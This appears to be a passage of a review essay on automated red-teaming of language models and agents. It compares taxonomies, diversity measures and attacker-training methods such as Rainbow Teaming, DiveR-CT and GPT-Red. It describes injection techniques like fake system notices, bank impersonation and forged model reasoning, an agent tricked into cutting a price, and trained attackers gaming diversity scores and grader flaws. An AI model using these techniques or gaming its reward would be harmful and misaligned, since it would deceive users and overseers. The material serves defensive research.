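The attacker rewarded for low word overlap almost eliminated that overlap, but the embedding similarity of its attacks went up. Wen and colleagues read the attacks and found that this attacker had varied its capital letters and phrasing. The attacker with the embedding reward had put irrelevant questions in front of the same core injection, much like the passage about roses. The language model judge gave these attacks a similarity of 0.01, so it also failed to detect the repeated injection.

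In the last row, the bare goals, such as unlocking a door or moving some files, score as more varied than most of the attacks because they describe different tasks. A collection of attacks can therefore look diverse only because its goals are. Damianakis and Psounis avoid most of this effect by replacing each goal with a placeholder before they compute embeddings.

Wen and colleagues describe their reading of the attacks in general terms and print a few pairs. They don't count how many attacks shared a strategy, so the experiment shows that attackers can game these scores but not how much of the measured diversity was fake. They also found that separate training runs led to different strategies, so restarting training may be a simple way to get some real variety.

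*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* measures novelty differently, by learning a dictionary of recurring patterns from a fixed set of attacks and scoring how well the dictionary accounts for later ones. During training without a diversity reward, this score rose from 0.797 to 0.860, which means the attacks became less new. With a diversity reward, it fell from 0.777 to 0.659. However, the reward also used a dictionary, so the fall is weak evidence that the attacks were new in any other respect. A diversity score is more convincing if the attacker was never rewarded on that score or a closely related one.

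### The PIATLAS taxonomy

The taxonomy of 34 techniques that Damianakis and Psounis used in their AUTOPI experiments is called PIATLAS, and it covers prompt injections. To derive it, Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed and asked which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They found six, and each became a class:

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Example in an email to the assistant |
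|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | The payment appears as one more step in the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 5 | The text imitates the format of a system notice |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 8 | The request is in code or a foreign language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | The sender claims to be the user's bank |
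| Scenario framing | The situation | 4 | The email presents the payment as part of a game |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 3 | The email forbids the assistant to ask for confirmation |

The techniques are divided into 131 sub-techniques, or 132 in the version that AUTOPI uses. The labels apply to pieces of text, so one email can have several. A sender's claim to be the bank is social engineering if it is written in ordinary prose, and structural spoofing if it is made through a fake system tag.

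The level of detail has a large effect on how diverse a collection seems. The 4,663 benchmark templates contain all six classes, 41 combinations of classes and 631 combinations of techniques. In their AUTOPI paper, Damianakis and Psounis report coverage of classes, techniques and sub-techniques, and count each one as covered after one successful injection. This makes attackers comparable, but a technique that works once counts as much as one that works in every scenario.

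A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels. The first author independently labelled 300 templates, and the two sets agreed closely, scoring 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the first author helped design the taxonomy, which favours agreement, so it remains unclear whether outsiders who read the definitions would assign the same labels.

Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic and say that new attacks could require a seventh. As evidence that six are enough for now, they went through 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, with 1,488 categories between them. They placed 779 categories in at least one class. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, and none of the 1,488 required a new class. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their rules put any injection that fits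 no other class into instruction manipulation. An attack that worked in an entirely new way would go there too, and no one could tell from the labels that it was new. They also add a class only after its attacks have appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, so the taxonomy will always lag behind the newest attacks.

By design, PIATLAS doesn't cover novelty in the attacker's goal, how the attacker found the text, how the text reaches the model, or the order of turns in a conversation. If an attacker moves a known text from an email to a calendar invitation, PIATLAS records no change, even if the assistant checks emails for injections but doesn't check invitations. A red team that uses the taxonomy needs a separate list of entry points.

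### Several meanings of complexity

An attack can be complex because it combines many techniques, takes many turns, is long, is hard to compress or took a lot of skilled work. Compressibility is the least familiar of these. A program such as LZW replaces repeated strings with short codes, so a repetitive text shrinks a lot and an irregular one hardly at all. Four invented attacks on the email assistant show how far the measures can disagree:

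| Attack | Techniques | Turns | Length | Compressibility | Skilled work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence that a specialist found by trial and error | 1 | 1 | 15 words | Low | Three weeks |
| A short plea, pasted 500 times | 1 | 1 | 5,000 words | Very high | None |
| A friendly exchange that slowly leads up to a payment | 1 | 30 | 3,000 words | Medium | An afternoon |
| A letter with a false identity, a fake notice and a passage in another language | 3 | 1 | 80 words | Low | An hour |

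The single sentence took by far the most work, but no measure of the text alone would show that. The friendly exchange has 30 turns, yet PIATLAS treats gradual escalation, in which the attacker builds on earlier commitments, as one technique. Compressibility is also a poor guide to skill, since anyone can type random letters, which barely compress.

Hours of skilled work are probably the most relevant measure for estimating how many people could carry out an attack, but they are the one measure that chat logs don't contain. They also apply only to the first attacker, because copying a published prompt takes seconds.

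### Two million recorded conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) is the largest study of complexity in real jailbreaks. It combines six public datasets containing 2,224,629 conversations in total. Most came from the general public, but two datasets came from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and another came from a website where people shared their wildest exchanges with ChatGPT.

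Software rated every conversation for toxicity. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the assistant's side did too. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 unsuccessful ones and 2.1 million normal conversations. From these they drew a more balanced sample of 103,981 conversations and applied twelve measures to it, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, LZW compression and how well a small language model could predict the text.

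With so much data, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the researchers relied on an effect size called Cliff's delta. For a random user message $X$ from one group and $Y$ from another, it is

$$\delta = P(X>Y) - P(X<Y).$$

Zero means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means that every message in the first group scores higher than every message in the second. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. Positive and negative values can cancel out in an average, but the individual values were also small, and only three exceeded 0.15 in size. All three compared successful jailbreaks with normal conversations. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer ($\delta = 0.20$, so the jailbreak is the longer message in about 60% of pairs), which counts as more complex on the study's scales. They also had a slightly less varied vocabulary ($-0.18$) and scored slightly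 lower on the compression measure ($-0.16$), both of which count as less complex.

The two DEF CON datasets differed from each other much more, by 0.45 in length and 0.39 in compression. The measures seem to depend more on the event and its tasks than on whether somebody is attacking a model. In the one large dataset with usable dates, users' messages became neither more toxic nor more complex over time. The assistant's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates.

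They conclude that users cannot get above a "bounded complexity ceiling", perhaps because human ingenuity is limited, and that attackers and defenders are not in an endless arms race.

Their definition of a jailbreak is a serious problem for this conclusion because it relies on toxicity software, which looks for offensive language. A polite request for a forged invoice, presented as part of a clever story, would count as a normal conversation, and a request in code probably would too. A user who just swears at the assistant counts as attempting a jailbreak. These errors make the two groups more alike and may remove some of the most elaborate attacks from the jailbreak group. The twelve measures also leave out the number of techniques and the hours of work.

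### Attackers who face a live defence

Records of a competition give a different picture. In LLMail-Inject, contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to get past its defences, which included filters and a model that judged incoming text. They could adapt after every failure. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 templates from the contest in the same way as the 4,663 from benchmarks and compared the share of templates in each class:

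| Class | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

Each column sums to the average number of classes per template, which is about 1.9 for the benchmarks and 3.3 for the competition. By this measure, the contestants' attacks were more complex.

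Damianakis and Psounis infer that adaptive attackers favour the classes that benchmarks neglect. The inference is convincing for obfuscation, which no benchmark has in more than 30% of its templates. For structural spoofing and social engineering, whether it holds depends on the benchmark. ASB supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and contains no social engineering, which lowers the average for that class. AgentDojo, which also tests AI agents, has structural spoofing in 94% of its 36 templates and social engineering in 89%, both higher than in the competition. Its templates average 2.9 classes each.

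The comparison doesn't prove that the defences caused the difference either, because no group of contestants attacked an undefended assistant. The sample over-represents emails that got the assistant to use its email tool. Near-duplicates are common, so a persistent contestant with a favourite method may count many times. The emails are also only attempts, and about 1.4% of the contest's distinct submissions achieved their goal. Even so, a defence tested only on average benchmark attacks has been tested against very little obfuscation, which contestants used in most of their emails.

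### Is there a complexity ceiling?

The competition concerned prompt injections and the mass-scale study by Creo and colleagues concerned jailbreaks, so one can't directly refute the other. But the competition suggests a simpler reason why recorded jailbreaks are so plain. About a third of the toxic conversations in the mass-scale study got a toxic reply. People whose simple attempts work that often have little reason to try anything complicated, so their messages are weak evidence of what they could do against a stronger defence.

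Comparing typical messages is also a poor way to test for a ceiling on complexity, because a ceiling concerns the most complex messages. Suppose one successful jailbreak in a thousand were longer than every ordinary message, while the other 999 were no different from ordinary messages. Cliff's delta would be 0.001, and the researchers would classify the difference as negligible. They also found that complexity doesn't follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are relatively common, and took this as a sign of natural limits. But the exponential and lognormal distributions they tested as alternatives have no upper limit either.

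Some attackers don't appear in such records at all. Somebody with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it out of public chat logs, and a professional may develop it on a private copy of an open model. Creo and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that their data reflect only what users attempted during the study period and that researchers might develop more sophisticated attacks for others to copy. They warn that publishing such attacks could upset the balance. An automated attacker like the one Wen and colleagues trained isn't limited by human ingenuity.

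Publicly disclosed incidents are not very complex, but they show why low complexity is not reassuring. Damianakis and Psounis analysed thirteen from 2024 to 2026, including thefts of data through Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack's AI assistant. None used more than three classes, and the average was again about 1.9. Many depended mainly on how the text reached the model, for example in a web-page comment that human readers never see. The Copilot attack, which arrived by email, also had to get past a filter, so its instructions were written to look like routine steps for the human recipient.

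## Experiments with automated attackers rewarded for novelty

Records of real attacks mostly show what people tried when simple methods were good enough. Researchers can instead train an attacker model and try to keep it searching after its first success. This is difficult because trained attackers tend to settle on whatever works first. In an early case, Perez and colleagues' attacker put the same word in 78% of its questions.

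### Why a reward for success leads to repetition

Suppose an automated attacker has two ways of getting the email assistant to pay a stranger. A letter posing as the user's bank works 60% of the time, and a fake system notice works 50% of the time. If a share $q$ of its emails are bank letters, the expected success rate is

$$0.6q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.1q .$$

This is highest at $q=1$, so training pushes the attacker to stop using the fake notice. The success rate rises only from 55% for an even mix to 60%, and the developer no longer learns about the second weakness. If both methods worked equally well, every mix would earn the same reward. The attacker could still settle on one after some early luck, because reinforcement learning makes recently rewarded behavior more likely.

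In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) give this explanation and add that the usual reward does not encourage new attacks. An attacker can therefore keep some randomness and still choose among a few attacks that worked before.

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the language model the attacker started from. This keeps the text readable and preserves some variety, but also holds the attacker close to a model that may be bad at attacking. Hong and colleagues found that stronger penalties gave more variety but fewer toxic replies, and no setting did well on both. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly also increased variety, but far less than the method they propose.

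### Adding a reward for novelty

That method, curiosity-driven red teaming, borrows from a branch of reinforcement learning in which programs earn extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Let $z$ be the instruction given to the attacker, $x$ the attack it writes, $y$ the target's reply and $\pi(x\mid z)$ the probability that the attacker writes $x$. Training maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x\mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x).$$

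$R(y)$ is the harmfulness score of the reply, and the term with $\beta$ is the penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other two terms are new. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which gives a higher reward for attacks the attacker was unlikely to write and so keeps its choices random. The $B_i$ are novelty rewards for attacks that differ from earlier ones.

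In the two-method example, the entropy bonus changes the best mix to

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{0.1/\lambda_E}.$$

With $\lambda_E = 0.1$, 73% of the emails are bank letters, and with $\lambda_E = 0.02$, 99% are. But this calculation treats each method as a single text. A real attacker can write the bank letter in thousands of ways and collect most of the bonus by choosing randomly among them. The bonus also doesn't depend on what the attacker wrote earlier.

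The novelty rewards do depend on earlier attacks. One is the negative of Self-BLEU, the word-overlap score, and the other is the negative of the summed embedding similarity to every attack generated so far in training. Each time the attacker repeats an attack, that attack's novelty falls, so a different attack should eventually earn a higher reward.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a very small model with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. In one task, it added a few words to a truncated film review so that another copy of GPT-2 would continue it with toxic text. The attacker rewarded for novelty got about as many toxic replies as earlier trained attackers and wrote more varied prompts. In another task, against two models trained to follow instructions, it got more toxic replies than the earlier attackers and again wrote more varied prompts. Hong and colleagues suspect that effective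 prompts were harder to find in this task, so exploring more also led to more successes.

They also tested the new terms separately on the film reviews. The entropy bonus alone did little. The word-overlap reward improved variety by both of their measures, and all the terms together improved it most. However, the two measures, word overlap and embedding distance, closely resemble the attacker's own reward.

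Meta had reported no toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat on an established set of prompts. Most strikingly, the tiny attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies from this model that a classifier labelled as toxic. But the published examples are surprisingly mild. In one, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, Llama tells a user who asked about being a doctor that this is impossible because the user is a language model. In another, it denies that college football is a real activity. These answers are bad but hardly toxic, and it is unclear how many of the 196 were failures of the classifier rather than of Llama. A novelty reward might make this problem worse by moving the attacker towards strange prompts, on which the classifier may be less reliable.

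### What happens as the history grows

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found another weakness in the curiosity reward. The reward compares each new attack with the whole history of attacks, so each added entry makes less difference as the history grows.

For example, suppose the attacker has already written 1,000 nearly identical bank letters, and then discovers an email about a lottery prize whose similarity to them is only 0.2. It sends the lottery email 100 times. The average similarity of yet another copy to the history is

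$$\frac{1000\times 0.2 + 100\times 1}{1100} = 0.27.$$

A new kind of email with a similarity of 0.3 to everything in the history would score worse than the 101st copy of the lottery email. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare each attack only with its nearest neighbours in the history. With a single nearest neighbour, the copy has a similarity of 1 and the new kind has 0.3, so the new kind scores much higher.

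They also change the role of success. Earlier methods reward an attack for making the reply as harmful as possible, even though a harm score of 0.96 is hardly more useful to a red team than one of 0.83. DiveR-CT sets a threshold and maximises novelty, provided that the attacks reach the threshold on average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\text{novelty}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{harm score}] \ge d .$$

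If the attacks fall below the success threshold, training automatically puts more weight on success, then reduces that weight once they are above it. The full version also keeps the entropy bonus and the reference-model penalty, and has a second threshold for readable text. The curiosity method uses fixed weights, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge may need tuning for each model or task. Zhao and colleagues report that the fixed weights led to a drastic fall in success against more robust Llama models. They also report that their method produced more varied attacks than the curiosity method at every level of success they compared, and that models were safer after training on the more varied attacks.

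### An archive with a place for every kind of attack

Another way to prevent collapse is to keep different kinds of attack from competing with each other. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming*, also from 2024, store attacks in a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack, the most effective found so far for that combination. No attacker model needs training, because existing language models do all the work in a repeated cycle:

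1. **Select.** The program picks a stored attack at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
2. **Mutate.** A language model rewrites the attack twice, once for the new harm and once for the new style. The program discards the result if it shares too many words with the original, which happens about 24% of the time.
3. **Judge.** The target answers the new attack, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the attack already in the cell. It does so several times with the order swapped, since judge models can favour whichever answer comes first.
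4. **Replace.** If the new answer is more unsafe, the new attack takes over the cell.

For the email assistant, the program might pick a bank letter that asks for a payment and target the cell for fake system notices that get the assistant to leak contacts. The first rewrite makes the letter ask for contacts instead of a payment, and the second turns the letter into a system notice. The bank letter stays in its own cell, so it can't replace the notice, however well it works.

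After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against two less robust models. The program had already removed weaker attacks from the archive, so these figures don't measure the chance that a single new attempt works. Success was lower when the program wrote each attack from scratch or rewrote attacks only within their own cells. An attack that works for one harm is apparently a useful starting point for another.

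Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, which uses a language model to refine attacks on one goal at a time. On a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours, the safety classifier Llama Guard counted 66 successful attacks by Rainbow Teaming, covering 41 behaviours, and 14 by PAIR, covering 11. Rainbow Teaming's attacks were also less similar to one another, with a Self-BLEU score of 0.51 compared with 0.74 for PAIR. But Rainbow Teaming's advantage in success is much less certain under the benchmark's own classifier, which counted successes on only seven behaviours for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR. An earlier version of PAIR with a different attacker model had succeeded on four. In a separate test on cyberattacks, an automated judge counted every attack in the archives as successful, while human experts agreed for only 80% to 94%, depending on the target.

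A grid doesn't guarantee that the texts in it are varied either. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check for shared words, the success rate rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the program put nearly the same text into many cells. The categories overlap, so one effective text can fit several.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse 1,200 attacks from twelve archives, then tested it on 300 attacks from three archives they had held out. The success rate of the held-out attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. When the researchers ran the whole search again on the trained model, 39% of the attacks in the new archive worked. The training helped a lot, but the held-out test greatly overstated the improvement, even though the model had never seen those particular attacks.

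Wang and colleagues combine this approach with training. They train several specialised attackers, rewarding each for producing the harm and style it is told to produce. They use a grid similar to the archive to select the attackers' training examples. They report a 27.63% improvement in coverage of the grid over earlier ways of training attackers. Because they rewarded the attackers for reaching particular cells, this result shows that the training worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence about attacks outside the grid.

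### Separating the goal from the method

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had one model produce a long list of goals for attacks and trained another to achieve them. They split the work because language models tend to write varied attacks that don't work, and training a model to write effective attacks tends to make them repetitive.

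Each goal comes with a simple example attack and a question that a judge model can answer, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. This allows training on prompt injections, which have no general test for harm because a reply can be right for one user and wrong for another. The attacker gets a reward for success and, on its first attempt, for staying close to the example. Since the examples differ, this second reward keeps attacks on different goals distinct from one another.

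The attacks still had similar styles, so the researchers had the attacker make five attempts in a row at each goal. The attacker saw its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and from the second attempt on, it was rewarded for making each attempt different from the earlier ones.

Changing the goal shouldn't count as a change of style, so they remove the goal from the embedding before comparing attacks. As a simplified example, suppose an embedding has one number for payments, one for contacts and one for posing as a bank. A bank letter that asks for money is $(1,0,1)$ and one that asks for contacts is $(0,1,1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, which makes them look quite different. With the two goal numbers set to zero, both become $(0,0,1)$ and the similarity is 1. In a real embedding, no single number stands for a goal, so the method finds the directions that the example attacks span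 and subtracts them. If $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is what remains, the reward for attempt $T$ is

$$R_{\text{Div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the attack on attempt $t$. Only the most similar earlier attempt counts.

The full reward multiplies the parts together instead of adding them:

$$R = R_{\text{Success}} \times R_{\text{Example}} \times R_{\text{Div}} \times R_{\text{Length}} .$$

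If the scores were added, an attack with a success score of 1 and a diversity score of 0.05 would total 1.05, more than the total of 1 for an attack with 0.5 on both. When the scores are multiplied, the first attack gets 0.05 and the second gets 0.25, so the attacker can't make up for constant repetition with a high success rate. The length term is meant to prevent the attacker from raising its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

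The team tested these methods on jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, and included the curiosity reward and a reward for success alone. Every trained method had three runs, and higher diversity scores mean more variety:

| Method | Diversity of attacks | Diversity of styles | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
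| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, single attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with novelty measured on style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Training on several attempts made attacks much more varied but somewhat less successful. The curiosity attacker did worse on both variety and success, but its success rate varied greatly between runs, and Hong and colleagues had warned that its weights might need tuning. Beutel and colleagues add that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their measured diversity.

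The jailbreak results have a serious problem, though. The success rates in the table count any reply that OpenAI's moderation model flagged as unsafe. When the researchers counted only replies that met the attacker's assigned goal, success was 15% for the single-attempt method and 3% for the methods with several attempts. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation model and ignore their instructions, so the long list of goals, which was supposed to supply much of the variety, had little influence on what the attackers did.

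With prompt injections, the goal was the only test of success, so the attackers couldn't ignore it. Untrained attackers succeeded 2% of the time and trained ones 32% to 42%. But the gain in variety is doubtful here, because the differences in style diversity were about as large as the variation between runs. Style diversity was 0.56 for a single attempt, 0.50 for several attempts and 0.62 with the style reward.

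The diversity reward also compares an attack only with earlier attempts at the same goal. An attacker could learn one fixed series of five styles and use it for every goal without losing any of this reward. The curiosity method avoids this problem by comparing each attack with everything written so far, but that makes it vulnerable to a growing history.

### Diversity collapse in newer models

All this work assumes that attackers trained only for success lose variety in their attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this with newer models, a newer training method and a criterion set in advance. Tava sought to reproduce a loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported when they trained an attacker and a defender together.

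The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each round, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier marked each attack as a success or a failure. If $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the training signal for attack $i$ is roughly

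$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation for the 16 attacks on the same request. Attacks that did better than the average become more likely. If all 16 succeed, the signal is zero, and nothing pushes the attacker to look for a different way of succeeding.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests at regular intervals. For each request $b$, let $d_b(u)$ be the average embedding distance between pairs of these attacks after $u$ training updates. The measure, called attack diversity retention, is

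$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)} .$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. The measure compares only attacks on the same request, so differences between requests can't make the attacker look more varied than it is.

The criterion for a loss of diversity was a value whose whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.75, in an attacker that had also become more successful. Three runs gave the following results, with the share of requests on which the first attack worked against the original defender in brackets:

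| Rounds completed | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (4%) | 1 (0%) | 1 (0%) |
| 4 | 1.08 (42%) | 0.84 (4%) | 0.79 (35%) |
| 8 | 0.67 (92%) | 0.77 (38%) | 0.79 (58%) |
| 12 | 0.63 (85%) | 0.61 (58%) | 0.63 (77%) |

All three runs first met the criterion after twelve rounds. Variety increased at first in two of them. In run 2, the measure reached 1.66 after the second update, so a team that checked only early in training would have concluded that the attacker was becoming more creative.

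The kinds of attack also changed. Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven families by their embeddings. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. The extent of the collapse varied between runs. By the last update, this family made up 79% of successes in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, where three other families also had substantial shares. Runs with an embedding score of about 0.63 can evidently have very different mixtures of techniques. This is a reason to report both the score and the mixture of families, although the families come from the same embedding model as the score and no person checked the labels.

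Longer attacks may explain part of the fall, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. The average length almost doubled in run 1 and more than doubled in run 3. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. These were still well below 1, but the confidence intervals now extended past 0.75.

A bigger weakness is that Tava decided to stop the experiment, for budget reasons, after seeing checkpoints at which all three runs were below the threshold. Since the values fluctuated (run 1 had already fallen to 0.66 and recovered to 0.83), stopping at a favourable moment may exaggerate the loss. Tava acknowledges this and calls the intervals nominal. All three runs used the same 26 requests, and Tava never ran the planned tests of the attacks on other requests. There was no comparison run against a fixed defender, so the experiment can't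 show whether training the two models together contributed to the loss. The results are evidence that diversity collapse occurs in small open models, but they don't establish how large the effect is elsewhere.

### GPT-Red and training against many defenders

Developers can change an attacker's opponents so that one kind of attack no longer wins, instead of rewarding novelty directly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained this way, starting from GPT-5.5 and using roughly as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model.

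The training is a form of self-play, in which the attacker and the defenders improve by competing. In a typical prompt-injection exercise, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results, and the attacker can change one piece of the material the defender reads. The attacker has a goal, such as extracting private data. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on its reactions before submitting a final version. Programs and judge models reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attack demands, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

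In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on. This should prevent a permanent collapse, since no single attack works for long. But in preliminary experiments with one defender, the attacker often still settled on a narrow class of strategies. When only the attacker was trained, it did well against the defender it had trained on but poorly against others, and it was more likely to collapse than when both were trained.

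Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were very robust to different types of attack. Suppose one version of the email assistant falls for the bank letter 60% of the time but never for the fake notice, and another falls for the notice 50% of the time but never for the letter. If the attacker meets each version equally often, using only the letter succeeds 30% of the time, while first finding out which version it faces and then picking the right method succeeds 55% of the time. A reward for success alone is then enough to make the attacker learn both methods and how to choose between them.

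The incentive disappears if one attack works on every defender. This is a real possibility, because the best-known attack GPT-Red found, forged model reasoning, works reliably against a wide range of models. In this attack, the planted text imitates the private notes a model writes while working on a problem, and the model continues as if it had written them.

The researchers checked whether the attacker was adapting to its opponents by training an early version against nine fixed defenders and trying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. This is good evidence that the attacker tailored its attacks, but weaker evidence that it found many techniques, because two versions of the same technique could also fail to transfer if they depend on small details of wording.

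Attacks also became more complex during training. Early on, the attacker mostly wrote blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, and stronger attacks such as the forged reasoning appeared only later. This fits the suggestion that recorded jailbreaks are simple because simple attempts often work. GPT-Red faced defenders that had already learned to resist such attempts. But Wallace and colleagues base the trend on reading the attacks and don't give a complexity score.

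The same is true of their claim that GPT-Red shows strong diversity "from qualitative inspection", even across repeated attempts in the same exercise. They print eight randomly chosen examples, with goals that range from stealing credentials to installing a malicious package. At least three include forged model reasoning. Eight examples are too few to estimate how common any technique is, so it remains possible that GPT-Red relies heavily on one of them. Counting techniques by a fixed taxonomy at several points in training would be much more informative. So would a run with a single defender and the same computing power, because the evidence that many defenders help comes partly from preliminary experiments that the paper only summarises.

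Some apparent discoveries were also flaws in the tests, because a search for anything new will find flaws in the grader too. In one exercise, the rules forbade the defender from using certain symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the ordinary characters of the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

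### Whether automated attackers invent or recombine

An attacker recombines if it joins or adapts known techniques, and invents if it finds one that nobody had described. A defender can prepare for recombination by listing known techniques and testing them together, but can't list techniques that nobody has thought of.

Rainbow Teaming is designed to recombine predefined categories of harm and style. It can produce combinations that no person has tried, but it can't add a style to the ten that its makers defined. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions could discover categories automatically. Wang and colleagues also use a grid to set each attacker's target. The curiosity method and DiveR-CT have no predefined categories, so in principle they could find any kind of attack, but they reward distance between texts and can't distinguish a new technique from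 an odd wording of an old one.

Forged model reasoning is the best candidate for a technique that an automated attacker invented. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red found it independently, and another research group discovered it at about the same time. Nobody seems to have given GPT-Red the technique as an example. Whether it counts as an invention depends on how finely techniques are distinguished. In the PIATLAS taxonomy, it would probably fall under structural spoofing, the class for text that imitates a different source. Attackers had long forged system notices, so forging the model's own thoughts could be seen as a new version of an old idea. The new version still mattered a great deal for defenders. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 withstood only 5.2% of these attacks. It had been trained to resist instructions from untrusted sources, but not with attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6,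 which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, withstood 95.9%.

Other successes look more like skilled use of familiar methods. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message with fabricated data that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut a price to 50 cents. Impersonating an administrator is an old trick, but GPT-Red found a new version that worked on this system.

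The exercises also limit what GPT-Red can invent. People or programs usually set the task, the attacker's goal and the place where the planted text will go, and GPT-Red then searches for text that works in that scenario. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

It is also hard to prove that a language model invented anything, because the idea may have been in its training data. One could test this by taking a model whose training data ends before a technique became public, training it as an attacker, and checking whether it finds the technique. If it found several techniques that took people years to discover, that would be strong evidence of invention.

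## Experiments on coverage against depth

The earlier calculation, which divided 1,000 attempts among 100 techniques, had to assume how many techniques work and how much an attacker improves with practice. Two 2026 systems for attacking AI agents provide measurements in place of these assumptions, because each can search widely, deeply, or both.

### Exploring and exploiting in ASPIRE

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that designs whole scenarios as well as the wording of an injection. Each test starts as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment, which is the place where the planted text goes. For the email assistant, one combination would be a wrong payment caused by a fake routine notice in a calendar invitation. A language model then writes the planted text and an innocent user request that will make the assistant read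 it, such as a question about next week's appointments.

ASPIRE keeps a map of the routes that planted text could take through the agent, for example from the calendar to the agent's planning and on to the payment tool. After each test, it records which steps on the route worked, which the agent blocked and which remain untested. Two searches use this map to choose the next tests. The explore search targets consequences that no test has achieved yet and environments with few tests. The exploit search works on near misses and known successes. If the agent read the invitation and planned the payment but entered the wrong account number, the exploit search tries to fix that step. If the payment went through, it checks whether the same method works from another environment.

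A run has eight rounds, and each search can propose up to eight tests per round. He and colleagues ran the searches separately and together, and counted every combination with at least one success as one vulnerability:

| Search | Success rate per test | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

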